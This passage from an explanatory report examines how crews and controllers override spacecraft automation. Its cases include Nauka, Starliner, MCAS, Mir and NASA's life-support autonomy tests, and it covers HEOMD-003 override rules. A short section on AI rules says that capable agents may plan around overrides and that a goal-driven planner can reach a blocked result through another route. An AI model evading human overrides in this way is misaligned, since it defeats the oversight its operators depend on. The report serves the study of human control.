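People noticed the thrusters firing almost immediately. NASA flight director Zebulon Scoville saw an error message about the gyroscopes that hold the station's orientation and first wondered whether it was false, then saw the thrusters firing on video (Gizmodo, 2021). The astronauts could see them too, according to Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin*.

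Controllers could not shut off Nauka's thrusters right away because the module had docked so recently that nobody could yet send it commands through the station. It would accept them only directly from ground stations in Russia, and the next pass over one was about 70 minutes away. Controllers in Moscow instead fired thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, to push the other way. Nauka was better placed to turn the station, so they also fired the thrusters of a docked cargo ship. The thrusters pushed against each other for about 15 minutes, until Nauka's cut out, probably because they had run out of fuel.

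By then the station had turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half full turns, according to later analysis. NASA had first put the figure at 45 degrees. The controllers lost contact with the crew twice, for four minutes and then for seven. NASA said that the crew were never in danger and that the rate of turn was well within the station's limits, but the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told Gizmodo that losing control of orientation risks breaking up the whole structure.

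The controllers' countermeasure probably limited the damage, but they never gained control of the module causing the problem. An off switch like Remote Agent's would have solved it, if the switch had worked from the moment of docking. Near Mars, with a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the first advice from Earth could not have arrived until 40 minutes after the thrusters started, so the crew or the ship's software would have had to act alone.

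### Flying by hand on Starliner and Artemis II

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first crewed flight in June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, its software switched off five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters because they were not performing properly. The commander, Butch Wilmore, was flying by hand for part of this time. He later said that after the fourth failure he could no longer fully control the capsule's movement, and that he doubted it could safely return to Earth in that state. Mission Control asked him to take his hands off the controls while it reset the thrusters. Four of the five worked again, and the automatic system completed the docking.

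So a manual takeover was only part of the solution. Wilmore kept the capsule steady, but he could not use thrusters that the software had disabled. People on the ground had to decide which thrusters were safe to use again and send the commands to re-enable them. The crew of a Mars ship would need to be able to do this themselves, with enough data to tell whether a thruster had failed or the software had disabled it by mistake.

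Artemis II, which flew around the Moon in April 2026, is a milder example. In a planned handling test, its crew steered their Orion capsule by hand near the spent upper stage of their rocket. The test is evidence that people could fly the capsule, but it does not show how well they would do so in an emergency.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Had anyone planned for this fault? | Was there a way to make a change? | Was the expertise aboard? | Would the method work with a Mars delay? |
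|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 14 | No | Yes, the crew could write to the computer's memory | Partly | Yes, if the landing could wait |
| Remote Agent | No | Yes, by commands, new goals or the off switch | No crew aboard | Yes |
| Ammonia alarm | For a leak, but not for false evidence of one | Yes, controllers could restart the equipment | For the evacuation, not the diagnosis | Yes for the evacuation, slowly for the diagnosis |
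| Nauka | Apparently not | Not on Nauka itself | Mostly on the ground | No, unless the crew or software acted alone |
| Starliner | For single failures, but not for so many | Yes, by manual control and thruster resets | For the flying, not the resets | Only if the crew could reset the thrusters |

The most useful ways to intervene were general ones. The Apollo computer's keyboard let the crew change almost anything in memory, so they could use it to make the computer treat a landing as an abort, even though it wasn't provided for that purpose. A menu of approved settings would have been safer on an ordinary day but would not have let them fix this problem. The same freedom could also lead a crew to make a change that kept the descent guidance from starting, as happened in the simulator.

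For a Mars mission, the least encouraging part is the expertise the fix required. Mitchell knew the lunar module exceptionally well, having helped build it at the manufacturer and worked out emergency procedures in a simulator during Apollo 13. He still could not have devised the fix alone in the time available, because he lacked the programmers' knowledge of the code and a simulator where a first attempt could fail safely. A Mars crew could carry a good simulator, and AI software might supply much of the programmers' knowledge, so this gap may be narrower by the first Mars mission.

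Delay matters much less if the crew can make the situation safe for a few hours. The ammonia alarm is a good model because the response aboard was immediate and experts on Earth could then investigate slowly. This approach would not have worked for Nauka, because the station had no safe state to wait in while the thrusters were firing.

### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

These cases don't show that stepping in usually works, even though nobody died in any of them. People remember and write up dramatic incidents, especially those that end well, so a handful of famous rescues is a selected sample. It leaves out interventions that made no difference, times when people would have done better to leave the automation alone, and accidents caused by a human takeover. Even within this sample, Nauka's thrusters might have stopped at about the same time if nobody had done anything.

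Stepping in can also create a hazard, as it did on the station in December 2013. A valve that controlled the temperature in one of the ammonia loops failed, and the ammonia became too cold. Defense Media Network's *A Narrative Around the Details* reports that controllers responded with steps planned in advance, some of which stopped the flow of water through a heat exchanger. Without that flow, the exchanger came very close to freezing, which could have ruptured it and let ammonia into the cabin, the kind of leak that the 2015 alarm falsely reported. An investigation traced the error to an assumption made during the station's design, that the right configuration would prevent any risk from cold ammonia.

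To estimate how often stepping in succeeds, researchers would need to count every time a crew or controllers changed what the automation was doing, including routine cases, and judge what would have happened if they hadn't. That judgment would be difficult even with complete records.

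## What must the crew be able to override, and when should the system refuse?

Nauka's controllers could not stop its thrusters because they had no way to send it a command. Whether a crew can command its spacecraft depends partly on what the space agency requires of its engineers. NASA's main requirements for missions beyond low Earth orbit are in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), also called HEOMD-003. Human rating is the process of certifying that a spacecraft is acceptably safe to carry people.

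Revision B took effect on 21 May 2024, and NASA appears to have issued no later one. It covers landers, habitats, spacesuits and deep-space ships, but not the Orion capsule or its rocket, which come under older rules. NASA's agency-wide standard from December 2023, NASA-STD-8719.29, has nearly the same requirements for crew control. Programmes can request a waiver from a requirement, but several senior officials must agree, including NASA's chief engineer and its chief health and medical officer.

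The technical requirements in HEOMD-003 are the best available guide to what NASA would demand of a Mars ship, but NASA has not yet settled whether they are applicable and adequate for Mars. The document lists that evaluation as unfinished work.

### When the crew must have control

Under requirement 5.3.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems wherever at least one of these conditions holds:

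- The crew need the ability to carry out the mission.
- It would prevent a catastrophic event, meaning one that could kill or permanently disable a crew member.
- It would prevent an abort.

NASA says this follows from the definition of human rating, which includes making effective use of what people can do. It argues that a crew improves the system's performance in many situations. Monitoring is on the list because the crew must know where the vehicle is, what condition it is in and what it is doing before they can decide whether to step in.

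The requirement allows the crew to operate several valves with one control, rather than a switch for each. Designers could give the crew control of every valve a computer can control, but nobody could manually operate all the valves that meter propellant to an engine. NASA's solution is a throttle, which moves several valves at once to increase or decrease thrust. The same approach suits life support. A crew member needs to be able to raise an oxygen generator's output, but probably doesn't need to control its individual valves.

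Somebody has to decide, years before launch, which controls would prevent a catastrophe, and this is difficult. No designer of the Apollo lunar module would have listed "enter a false program number" among the controls a crew needed for a landing, yet Apollo 14 needed it. The second condition can be read broadly, to cover any control that might save the crew in some scenario, which is nearly all of them, or narrowly, to cover only the scenarios that engineers have already analysed. NASA leaves the level of control to each programme. The Apollo case favours the broad reading, although each added control is another that the crew could press by mistake.

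### Overriding the automation

Under Requirement 5.3.2, the crew must be able to manually override the top level of the software, for example when it starts an abort, changes the spacecraft's configuration or switches modes. NASA says that designers should conclude this from the three conditions anyway, but that software at this level is critical enough to justify a separate rule.

The one exception is that the crew need not have an override if the transition to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. For example, if switching a lander to manual leaves its engine uncontrolled for a second, designers could reasonably block the switch at 30 metres above the surface and allow it at three kilometres.

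The exception depends on the danger of the handover, not on whether the crew have made a good decision. If software could refuse whenever it predicted a catastrophe, it would have final authority over every decision that mattered, even when its prediction was wrong. But the exception also allows a missing override to be excused by a handover that is dangerous only because it was badly designed. Reviewers should probably ask for evidence that no safer handover was feasible.

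NASA also requires some automation to work without the crew. Once a lander has begun its ascent from the Moon, it must be able to finish without help from the crew or Earth, because the forces might incapacitate the astronauts or the radio link might fail. The crew may still override the automation. NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* sets out the agency-wide standard for launches from Earth, which requires the spacecraft to start an abort by itself when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. People may not react in time.

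### Flying by hand

Under requirement 5.4.1, the crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. NASA calls this a fundamental element of crew survival. The most robust way to provide it is a separate flight control system that bypasses whatever has failed. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and give commands directly to the flight control system, so they can fly any path the vehicle is capable of.

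A menu of options from the guidance software does not meet the requirement. For example, a lander's crew might be offered three landing sites. The choice would help if the software had picked a poor site, but if it had miscalculated the lander's position, the lander could hit the same hillside whichever site the crew chose.

The requirement does not apply when there is nothing to steer, such as under parachutes. It also does not apply during roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch from Earth, because the limits on heat and structural stress are so tight that a pilot could only follow the guidance.

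When no failure has degraded the controls, the vehicle must handle well enough for pilots to rate it from 1 to 3 on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best. The crew also need displays, video, instruments or windows that show them what the vehicle is doing, because NASA considers manual control unsafe without them.

### Faulty software and slips by the crew

Requirement 5.2.6 calls for a way to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software if that behaviour would be catastrophic. NASA requires this because, even after testing, engineers can hardly ever prove that a complex program is free of such behaviour. The right mitigation depends on the phase of flight and how soon the behaviour would take effect.

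Backup computers may not help if they all run the same program, because an unexpected condition can make them all fail together. NASA prefers a backup that works differently and fully controls the hazard. Its next choice is to restart or repair the software before harm results, and its last is to accept the risk formally. Periods when a restart would take longer than the time to effect are what NASA calls "blackout zones". The requirement does not specify that a person must do the mitigating, so another program can do it. Run-time assurance is one way to build such a program.

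Under requirement 5.2.4, the spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, in space or on the ground, without a catastrophe. Under 5.2.5, it must still do so after any single system failure. NASA gives no separate reason for 5.2.4, but it explains its general approach in another rule: prevent human error if possible, then make it rarer and easier to correct, then limit its effects. Its reason for 5.2.5 is that a failure should not defeat the protection. For instance, if a computer requires confirmation before opening a vent, some other protection must remain when that computer fails.

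This is the closest NASA comes to telling a machine to refuse a human command. It covers accidental inputs, such as an elbow hitting a switch, but doesn't clearly cover deliberate commands from someone who has misjudged the situation. Those are harder to design for because the machine may be unable to distinguish a serious misjudgement from a clever rescue.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

Fighter aircraft have the best-known successful example of a machine that takes over from a person. Pilots of the F-16 sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or become disoriented and fly into the ground without realising it. Such crashes accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses but about three-quarters of pilot deaths. A warning is no use to somebody who is unconscious, so in 2014 the US Air Force began to equip the aircraft with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which NASA had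 helped to develop. It works as follows:

1. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to pull up now.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. As long as the path clears the ground by a set margin, it does nothing.
4. When the path is about to lose that margin, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
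5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

The designers had three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system avoids most of these interruptions by waiting until the last moment to act. Few pilots who were awake and aware of the ground would leave a recovery so late, so by then something has very probably gone wrong. A pilot who wants to continue can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

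In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet, faster than sound. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

This is better evidence than most accounts of rescues, because flight data show where each aircraft was heading and the physics of a dive is simple. The count may still be slightly too high, because the Arizona student was regaining consciousness as the recovery began, and a few of the others might also have woken in time. The system also depends on accurate navigation and an accurate map.

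### The 737 MAX and the automation that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX is the opposite case. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply for air to flow smoothly over its wings. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

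When a pilot raised the nose with the trim switches on his control column, MCAS stopped, waited about five seconds and pushed the nose down again. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over control to his first officer, who was less successful. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither knew it existed.

Pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had used them to save the same aircraft. The Ethiopian pilots used them too, but they then had to move the tail surface with a hand wheel, and at their speed the air pressed on the surface so hard that they couldn't turn the wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

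A reviewer who checked only whether the crew could override the software would have approved it. The override failed in one crash because the pilots didn't know what system they were working against, and in the other because the controls it left them were too weak. Boeing later redesigned the software to compare both sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

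### Progress and Mir

People with full manual control can also cause an accident. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was docking an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control. The ship normally docked automatically, but Russian controllers wanted to find out whether they could do without the automatic equipment, which was expensive and came from Ukraine.

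They had turned off the radar that would have given Tsibliyev the distance and closing speed. He had to judge both from a television picture in which Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates looked for the ship through the windows, but saw it too late to help. He braked, but the ship was already coming in too fast, and it hit a solar panel and then the hull of a module called Spektr. Air began to leak out, so the crew cut the cables that ran through the hatch and sealed off the module. This saved the station but left it without much of its power.

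Tsibliyev had little chance of succeeding in the test, though some Russian officials blamed him for the failure. He had last practised the procedure months earlier, and an attempt in March had also failed, with the ship passing close to Mir. Under NASA's current rules, his lack of distance and speed information would count as a defect in the manual control system.

It would also have helped if the cargo ship had been able to refuse the crew's commands. A simple monitor with its own range sensor could have made the ship back away whenever it approached too fast. HEOMD-003 requires that a crew be able to tell an approaching uncrewed spacecraft to hold, continue or break away, but it has no specific rule that the spacecraft should break away on its own when a crew member is steering it badly.

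### Weighing a refusal

Whether a machine should block a command depends on how often it is right when it objects and on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the human is wrong, given that the machine objects. Let L be the loss if a wrong command goes through, and B the loss if the machine blocks a right one. Blocking reduces the expected loss when:

pL > (1 − p)B

For the F-16, a wrong takeover causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing (B), while failing to take over when the pilot is wrong loses the aircraft and usually the pilot (L). If L is 1,000 times B, taking over is worthwhile even if the pilot is wrong in only about one case in 1,000. For MCAS, a wrong intervention could destroy the aircraft, so B was about as large as L. The software therefore needed to be right more than half the time, but with a broken sensor it was wrong every time.

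An easy override reduces the harm done when a machine objects wrongly, so a machine that people can easily overrule can object more often. For example, venting the cabin's air would kill a crew without spacesuits, but it might save a crew in suits if the cabin is on fire. Software that refused the command outright would be dangerous in a fire, particularly if the sensor that detects the suits had failed. It would be better to hold the command, explain why, and carry it out if a second crew member confirms. Backing a cargo ship away from a station usually means little more than another docking attempt, so there the machine can act without waiting for confirmation.

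Most refusals on a spacecraft should probably be delays, each with a stated reason and a way for the crew to override it. An absolute refusal makes sense only where handing over control would itself be fatal, or where nobody can think of a situation in which the command would be right. The second condition is hard to meet on a long mission, because the worst problems are the ones nobody anticipated.

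### The dispute over the lunar landers

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, but NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether it meets the manual control requirement. NASA's inspector general reported the disagreement on 10 March 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). The auditors also found that NASA's tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend". They warned that automation might become the only way to land if the problem isn't solved before the critical design review. SpaceX might also ask for a waiver to protect its schedule. Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, had not yet made its key decisions on manual control.

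The disagreement continued into May, when the inspector general's office mentioned it again in *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*.

NASA's position is based partly on history. *The Mars Tax*, in The Space Review, recounts that the auditors pointed out that crews used manual control on all six Apollo landings. The auditors also noted that NASA gave SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule a waiver on manual control only after the company had flown the cargo version for years. The lunar Starship will have no such record when it first carries a crew.

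The Apollo record is weaker evidence for manual control than it seems. The Apollo computer could not detect boulders, so the commanders had to find a clear spot themselves, and it still helped steady the module while they steered. A modern lander can carry sensors that detect hazards. No commander let the computer finish a landing, so nobody knows how well it would have done. The record does show that crews found manual control useful when the ground was not what the planners had expected.

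SpaceX evidently thinks its design is adequate, and it has had a similar argument with NASA before. The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica account of how Crew Dragon was designed. SpaceX wanted touchscreens with only limited flight commands, and NASA wanted something like a joystick. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then at SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that let the crew fly by hand through the touchscreens.

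There is a reasonable case for relying on automation. SpaceX has landed hundreds of rocket boosters without a pilot. The lunar Starship will stand 52 metres tall, and a clumsy touchdown could tip it over. Both lander companies must also land an uncrewed vehicle on the Moon before a crewed one. These flights will test the automatic landing in real conditions, but they can't test a pilot's landing. Pilots also need practice, and in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, worried that delays to Starship would leave astronauts too little time or equipment to train on its controls.

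But one successful uncrewed landing proves little about reliability. If engineers had no other evidence, a single success would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. They will also have simulations and ground tests, but these rest on the designers' assumptions. The Vanguard USA reported that NASA's safety advisory panel raised concerns in October 2026 about requiring only one such test from each company.

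NASA seems right to insist on a way to fly that does not depend on the automatic guidance, since the crew would need it when that guidance is wrong. It is less clear how much the crew should fly by hand beyond that. If they distrust the guidance while still high above the surface, they can abort to orbit. NASA requires the lander to be able to do this, but lets each programme decide how much of the descent the abort covers. Manual control matters most in the part of the descent where an abort would no longer work.

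NASA agreed to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons, as the auditors recommended. It has not yet chosen which lander will carry the first crew in 2028, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* quotes the programme's manager as saying NASA will wait as long as possible to decide.

### Human oversight in AI rules

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

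Article 14 covers the overseer's thinking more fully than HEOMD-003 does, and that thinking was a major part of the problem on the 737 MAX. Article 14 is less useful on handing over control. A hiring program can just stop, but on a spacecraft something else often has to take over before anyone stops the system.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a non-binding research agenda first drawn up in 2025 by researchers from many countries, includes off-switches and overrides among the ways of controlling AI. It treats keeping control of very capable agents as an open research problem. NASA's rules rest on the assumption that software will obey an override if engineers have built the override correctly. This assumption is safe for a valve controller but less so for an agent that can plan around obstacles.

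### What the spacecraft rules leave open

HEOMD-003 defines manual control as the ability to bypass automation and control a system directly. This suits a pilot, who can take the controls for ten minutes and land. It suits a Mars ship's crew less well if a planner divides power among dozens of machines all day, because four people don't have time to do the planner's work themselves.

The crew would usually want the planner to carry on with a different goal or an extra rule. In the earlier example of the laboratory furnace that the software kept switching back on, the crew needed to tell the software that cooling was now scarce. None of the override requirements clearly calls for the ability to redirect the planner in this way. A ship whose crew could only switch the planner off and run the equipment by hand would seem to comply, although one could argue that 5.3.1 requires more, because "control"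 might include setting goals and a new goal might prevent a catastrophe.

The rules also don't specify how long an override lasts or whether the software may resume on its own. MCAS showed how dangerous resuming can be, and an agent with a goal can resume in more ways than MCAS could. If a crew member closes a valve, a planner that still has its old goal may reach the same result through another valve. For the override to last, she must also be able to change the goal.

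## How can a crew member take over part of a system while the rest keeps running?

Crew members who step in usually need to control only one part of a system, such as a valve that has to stay shut while somebody replaces a filter. Adjustable autonomy lets them take control of that part and later hand it back, while the software keeps running everything else. Much of the practical experience with this approach comes from life support tests at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston between 1995 and 2004.

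### A person in place of any layer

The Johnson engineers used the three layers of 3T: planner, sequencer and fast control loops. In the version they built for the closed-chamber test of 1997, according to Dorais and colleagues, a person could replace any of the three layers. Her work depends on which one she replaces:

- In place of the planner, she decides on a strategy, such as how much oxygen to save for the waste incinerator. The sequencer still chooses the valve operations, and the bottom layer carries them out.
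- In place of the sequencer, she chooses the operations and their order, and the bottom layer still runs the hardware.
- In place of the bottom layer, she commands one device at a time, such as a single pump, and has to watch the readings and correct it herself.

People can replace the planner for a long time because its decisions are few and slow. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes a test of more than a year in which engineers did most of the planner's work while the two lower layers ran the plant day and night. Replacing the bottom layer is practical only for short periods or slow equipment. The design also helped the engineers build the system, because they could install the layers one at a time, from the bottom up, and do the work of the missing ones themselves.

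Some tasks routinely pass between people and machines, which engineers call traded control. At the Mars base that Dorais and colleagues imagined, crew members lift trays of ripe wheat onto a robot, which carries them to the harvesting area. The robot also takes trays of seedlings to the plant chamber, where the crew put them in the growth bays. These routine handovers need the same information as an emergency takeover would. The robot has to detect that a tray is aboard before it moves, and the crew need to know which task it is executing.

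### Taking over the oxygen supply, step by step

In the 1997 test, the agent moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew's chamber, a separate chamber of wheat, an airlock, the incinerator and several tanks. An engineer could take over the oxygen or the carbon dioxide without the other. Suppose she wants to try a new way of storing oxygen before the next incineration:

1. She turns off automatic oxygen transfer and nothing else. If the software had only one switch, she would also cut off the wheat's carbon dioxide and have to supply it by hand.
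2. The software stops sending commands to the oxygen equipment. Otherwise it might close a valve soon after she opened it, much as MCAS kept pushing down the nose of the 737 MAX.
3. She reroutes the gas with commands that go through the control software, so the software has a record of what she did. Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, in *Helping Humans*, recommend this route whenever possible, because it keeps the software's picture of the system up to date.
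4. Carbon dioxide transfer continues, and so does the monitoring of oxygen, because the designers kept the monitoring software separate from the software that gives commands. If manual control silenced the alarms, she would lose them just when she was trying something new.
5. She returns control, and the software checks the current state of the equipment before it acts. If it relied on its memory from before the takeover, it might try to fill a tank that she had already filled.

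The later water recovery software handled the last step well. Before commanding any valve or pump, it checked whether the device was already in the right state, and the sequencer skipped steps that somebody had already done. The software also recorded the state of the whole plant every 30 seconds. If a failure stopped a filtering cycle 20 minutes into one phase, for example, the software could set the valves for that phase, move its timer forward to 20 minutes and continue.

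Agents can also draw wrong conclusions from sensor data, so people need a way to correct them. *Adjustably Autonomous Multi-agent Plan Execution with an Internal Spacecraft Free-Flying Robot Prototype* (Dorais and Nicewarner, 2003) gives the example of a flying robot that cannot get through a hatch because an astronaut is in the way, and wrongly concludes that the hatch is closed. If the astronaut tells the robot that the hatch is open, it can plan routes through it again.

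### How much work was left in 1997

The agent ran round the clock for 73 of the 91 days the four people spent in the chamber. *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) lists four reasons why engineers outside took over: events that were new or that the software could not control, missing instruments, safety, and a preference for different tactics. For example, when the engineers lost some of the wheat because nutrients had leached away, they planted more and adjusted the nutrients by hand. They also had to keep the software from injecting carbon dioxide while people were in the plant chamber. Schreckenghost does not count the takeovers or report how many went wrong.

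In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the control workstation, or 112 hours a week. Dorais and colleagues report that gas transfer in 1997 needed six to eight hours a week, but their wording leaves it unclear whether that includes the shifts for burning waste and harvesting wheat. It does not. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, call those shifts additional, and the arithmetic agrees, since incineration alone averaged more than eight hours a week when it was running:

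| Work at the console | Hours each time | How often | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine support | 6–8 | Weekly | 6–8 |
| Incineration | 6 | Every 4 days | 10.5 |
| Planting and harvest | 3 | Every 16–24 days | 0.9–1.3 |
| Total | | | About 17–20 |

The real saving was therefore a little over 80% while the incinerator was in regular use, and over 90% when it was not. But 17 to 20 hours a week would still be a heavy load for a Mars crew. On the schedule that Dorais and colleagues reproduced, four people would have 28 hours a week to monitor and maintain the entire base, and moving gas would take 60 to 70% of that time. A flight system should need less time, because some of the incineration work in the test was on software that engineers had to start and connect by hand each time.

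The test cannot show that a crew could do this supervision, because the supervisors were engineers in a control room, some of whom had written the software. They didn't have to fit the work around exercise, repairs and experiments, and a mistake would not have affected their own air. Bonasso and colleagues recall that in all the tests before their water plant, the life support teams kept people on watch 24 hours a day because other equipment was not automated. The six to eight hours measure only the time spent at one console, in a building where other people were always present.

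It also wasn't a controlled comparison. The earlier tests used different equipment as well as different software, so part of the saving may have come from the equipment.

### The water recovery tests

The next project no longer needed anyone to watch the system at night. Its plant cleaned waste water, including urine and shower water from volunteers, in four stages. Microbes consumed organic matter and ammonia, membranes filtered out salts, an evaporator recovered water from the leftover brine, and a final unit brought the water to drinking standard. The software managed about 200 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). According to Bonasso and colleagues, it ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours in 2001 and 2002, or 98.75%.

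Although the plant ran "unattended," an engineer on duty checked the data every six hours, including weekends, and hardware failures forced the staff to halt it about 25 times. No crew depended on the water. Still, the staff left the software alone overnight for more than a year, which the 1997 team never did.

The plant worked well with a part out of service. For instance, the evaporator blew hot air across a wick that lasted about 45 days. When an engineer took the evaporator out of service to change the wick, she told the software, and the membrane unit sent its brine to an overflow tank. The plant pumped the brine back later. If the membrane unit itself stopped, the two stages after it ran out of input and went into standby, and the microbe unit slowed its feed pump to zero. Each stage mainly responded to its own inputs, so no central planner had to coordinate these changes. On a spacecraft,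 the size of the overflow tank would probably limit how long the evaporator could be out of service.

One takeover covered only a single automatic response. Staff sometimes had to purge the tubes of the microbe unit by hand, which lowered the pressure, and the software responded to low pressure by shutting equipment down. To avoid turning off the whole unit's automation, the engineers added a marker that staff could set from the display. While it was set, the software still warned of low pressure but did not shut equipment down. A timer removed the marker after 20 minutes.

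The timer restores the automatic shutdown if people forget to hand control back, a problem that the five steps of the oxygen example leave open. If nobody restores a suspended shutdown, the hazard is hidden because the system looks normal until it needs the protection. But a timer can expire too early. If a purge took 25 minutes, the software might shut the equipment down while somebody was still working on it, so a crew would want a warning shortly before the timer expires and a way to extend it.

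The worst failures happened when the layers stopped communicating. About every six weeks, a corrupted message stopped the sequencer overnight. An hour or so later the bottom layer also failed, and the pumps and valves kept their last settings. Once, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the final unit, and staff had to repack its filter beds by hand. Another time, air got into the membranes at high pressure and ruined them. The engineers then gave each part of the bottom layer a watchdog timer. Any part that received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes put its own equipment into a safe state. This protected the plant from network failures for the rest of the test.

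A person who replaces the sequencer can also stop responding, for example if she falls ill or answers an alarm elsewhere. The watchdog would probably not detect this, because it monitored the sequencer software, which keeps running while it passes on a person's commands. A pump that she had started might therefore keep running. A crewed system would need a second timer to detect when the person stops responding.

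The staff also tried taking over completely, which took a lot of their time. During a preliminary run in 2000, a failing power supply kept resetting a control computer, which stopped the pumps that fed the microbes. The microbes died after five or six hours without feed water, and after the first failure a new colony took two weeks to grow. The managers eventually took the first two stages off automatic control and ran them by hand, with people on watch around the clock. After the engineers replaced the power supply, the managers waited two weeks before they trusted the software again. They kept the night shifts for another two weeks, until the software caught a failed pump. A Mars crew couldn't staff those shifts, so it would have to choose between partial takeover and shutting the plant down.

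Tasks also moved from people to software. Microbes grew on the inside of the tubes, and staff had to blast them loose with air, eventually even at night and on weekends. About midway through the test, they asked for a scheduler to do it. By the end it was clearing one tube an hour, day and night, and people stepped in only for the few tubes where air was no longer enough. Staff could still set the pressure limit for each tube. A crew would probably also want to hand over the routine work while keeping the decisions that need judgement.

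### Getting permission to take over

The marker for purging worked for one job that engineers had anticipated. As more people work on a system, they can also interfere with one another, for example when one drains a tank that another is about to draw from. To deal with this, the Johnson engineers developed the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) system and tried it on the water plant. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes how DCI gives people authority to command equipment.

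Suppose an engineer wants to replace worn membranes. She asks DCI for permission. DCI looks up which parts of the plant the job affects and compares the current settings of eight valves and ten pumps with the settings the job needs. If nobody else has a claim on those parts, it grants her authority. The control agent then shuts down the membrane unit and puts the stages on either side into standby. If a step has to be done by hand, the agent asks her to do it and waits until she confirms. DCI then tells her she can start. When she finishes, she releases her authority, and DCI tells the agent it no longer has to keep the equipment in that state.

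Person b receives authority over component x only if:

¬Auth(a, y) for every agent a and every y that is x, is part of x, or contains x

Here Auth(a, y) means that agent a, human or software, already has authority over component y, and ¬ means "not". The system could grant authority over only five components: the four stages and the whole plant. Two engineers could therefore work at once, one on the microbe unit and the other on the final unit. But anyone who needed authority over a single pump had to take the whole stage it belonged to. A job that affected several stages, or the flow between them, locked the entire plant, so changing the membranes would have kept everyone else out of all four stages.

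Martin and colleagues chose this coarse rule because their software lacked detailed descriptions of what each job does. The rule had caused no difficulty in the few cases they had considered. But a Mars base would have many more machines and jobs, and locking the water supply so that one person could change a filter would soon annoy the rest of the crew.

For some jobs, DCI also suspended the agent's automatic responses. When an engineer cleared the microbe unit's tubes by hand, for example, DCI turned off the shutdowns that unusual pressures would have triggered. DCI generalized the purge marker by giving every job a description of the state the agent had to be in before a person could start.

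DCI's authority was only advisory. Anyone could walk up to the plant and switch off a pump, and anyone DCI had refused permission could still go ahead after reading the list of conflicts. The engineers were reluctant to enforce a refusal because a lockout might stop someone acting in an emergency. They were working on an override that would notify the others affected. This seems the right approach for a small, trained crew, where the main danger is that two people don't know about each other's work.

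Handing control back was the least finished part. If two jobs need the same valve closed, the agent should keep it closed until both jobs end. The locks prevented most such overlaps, but an override would allow them, and Martin and colleagues had only preliminary algorithms for deciding which changes to undo. The system also did not yet give the agent authority of its own, so it could not stop a person from starting work during one of the agent's critical operations.

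The water laboratory began using DCI on 28 January 2004, when only the final unit was being tested. *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reports that the control software lost communication at 5:30 that morning. DCI paged the engineer on duty, but his pager's battery was dead. Colleagues who reached the laboratory before him saw the fault but did not phone him because they assumed he already knew. He found out at 9:00. The team then gave pagers to all the engineers and reminded everyone to phone as well.

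The next two alarms were false. In a rehearsal that March, the team staged a fault while the duty engineer and his backup were in meetings, and the fix took about an hour. This is useful evidence about alerts and about finding someone to do a job, but the team's account of those months does not mention command authority. It is still unknown whether the permission system prevents conflicts in daily use.

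### Procedures that a person or a computer can run

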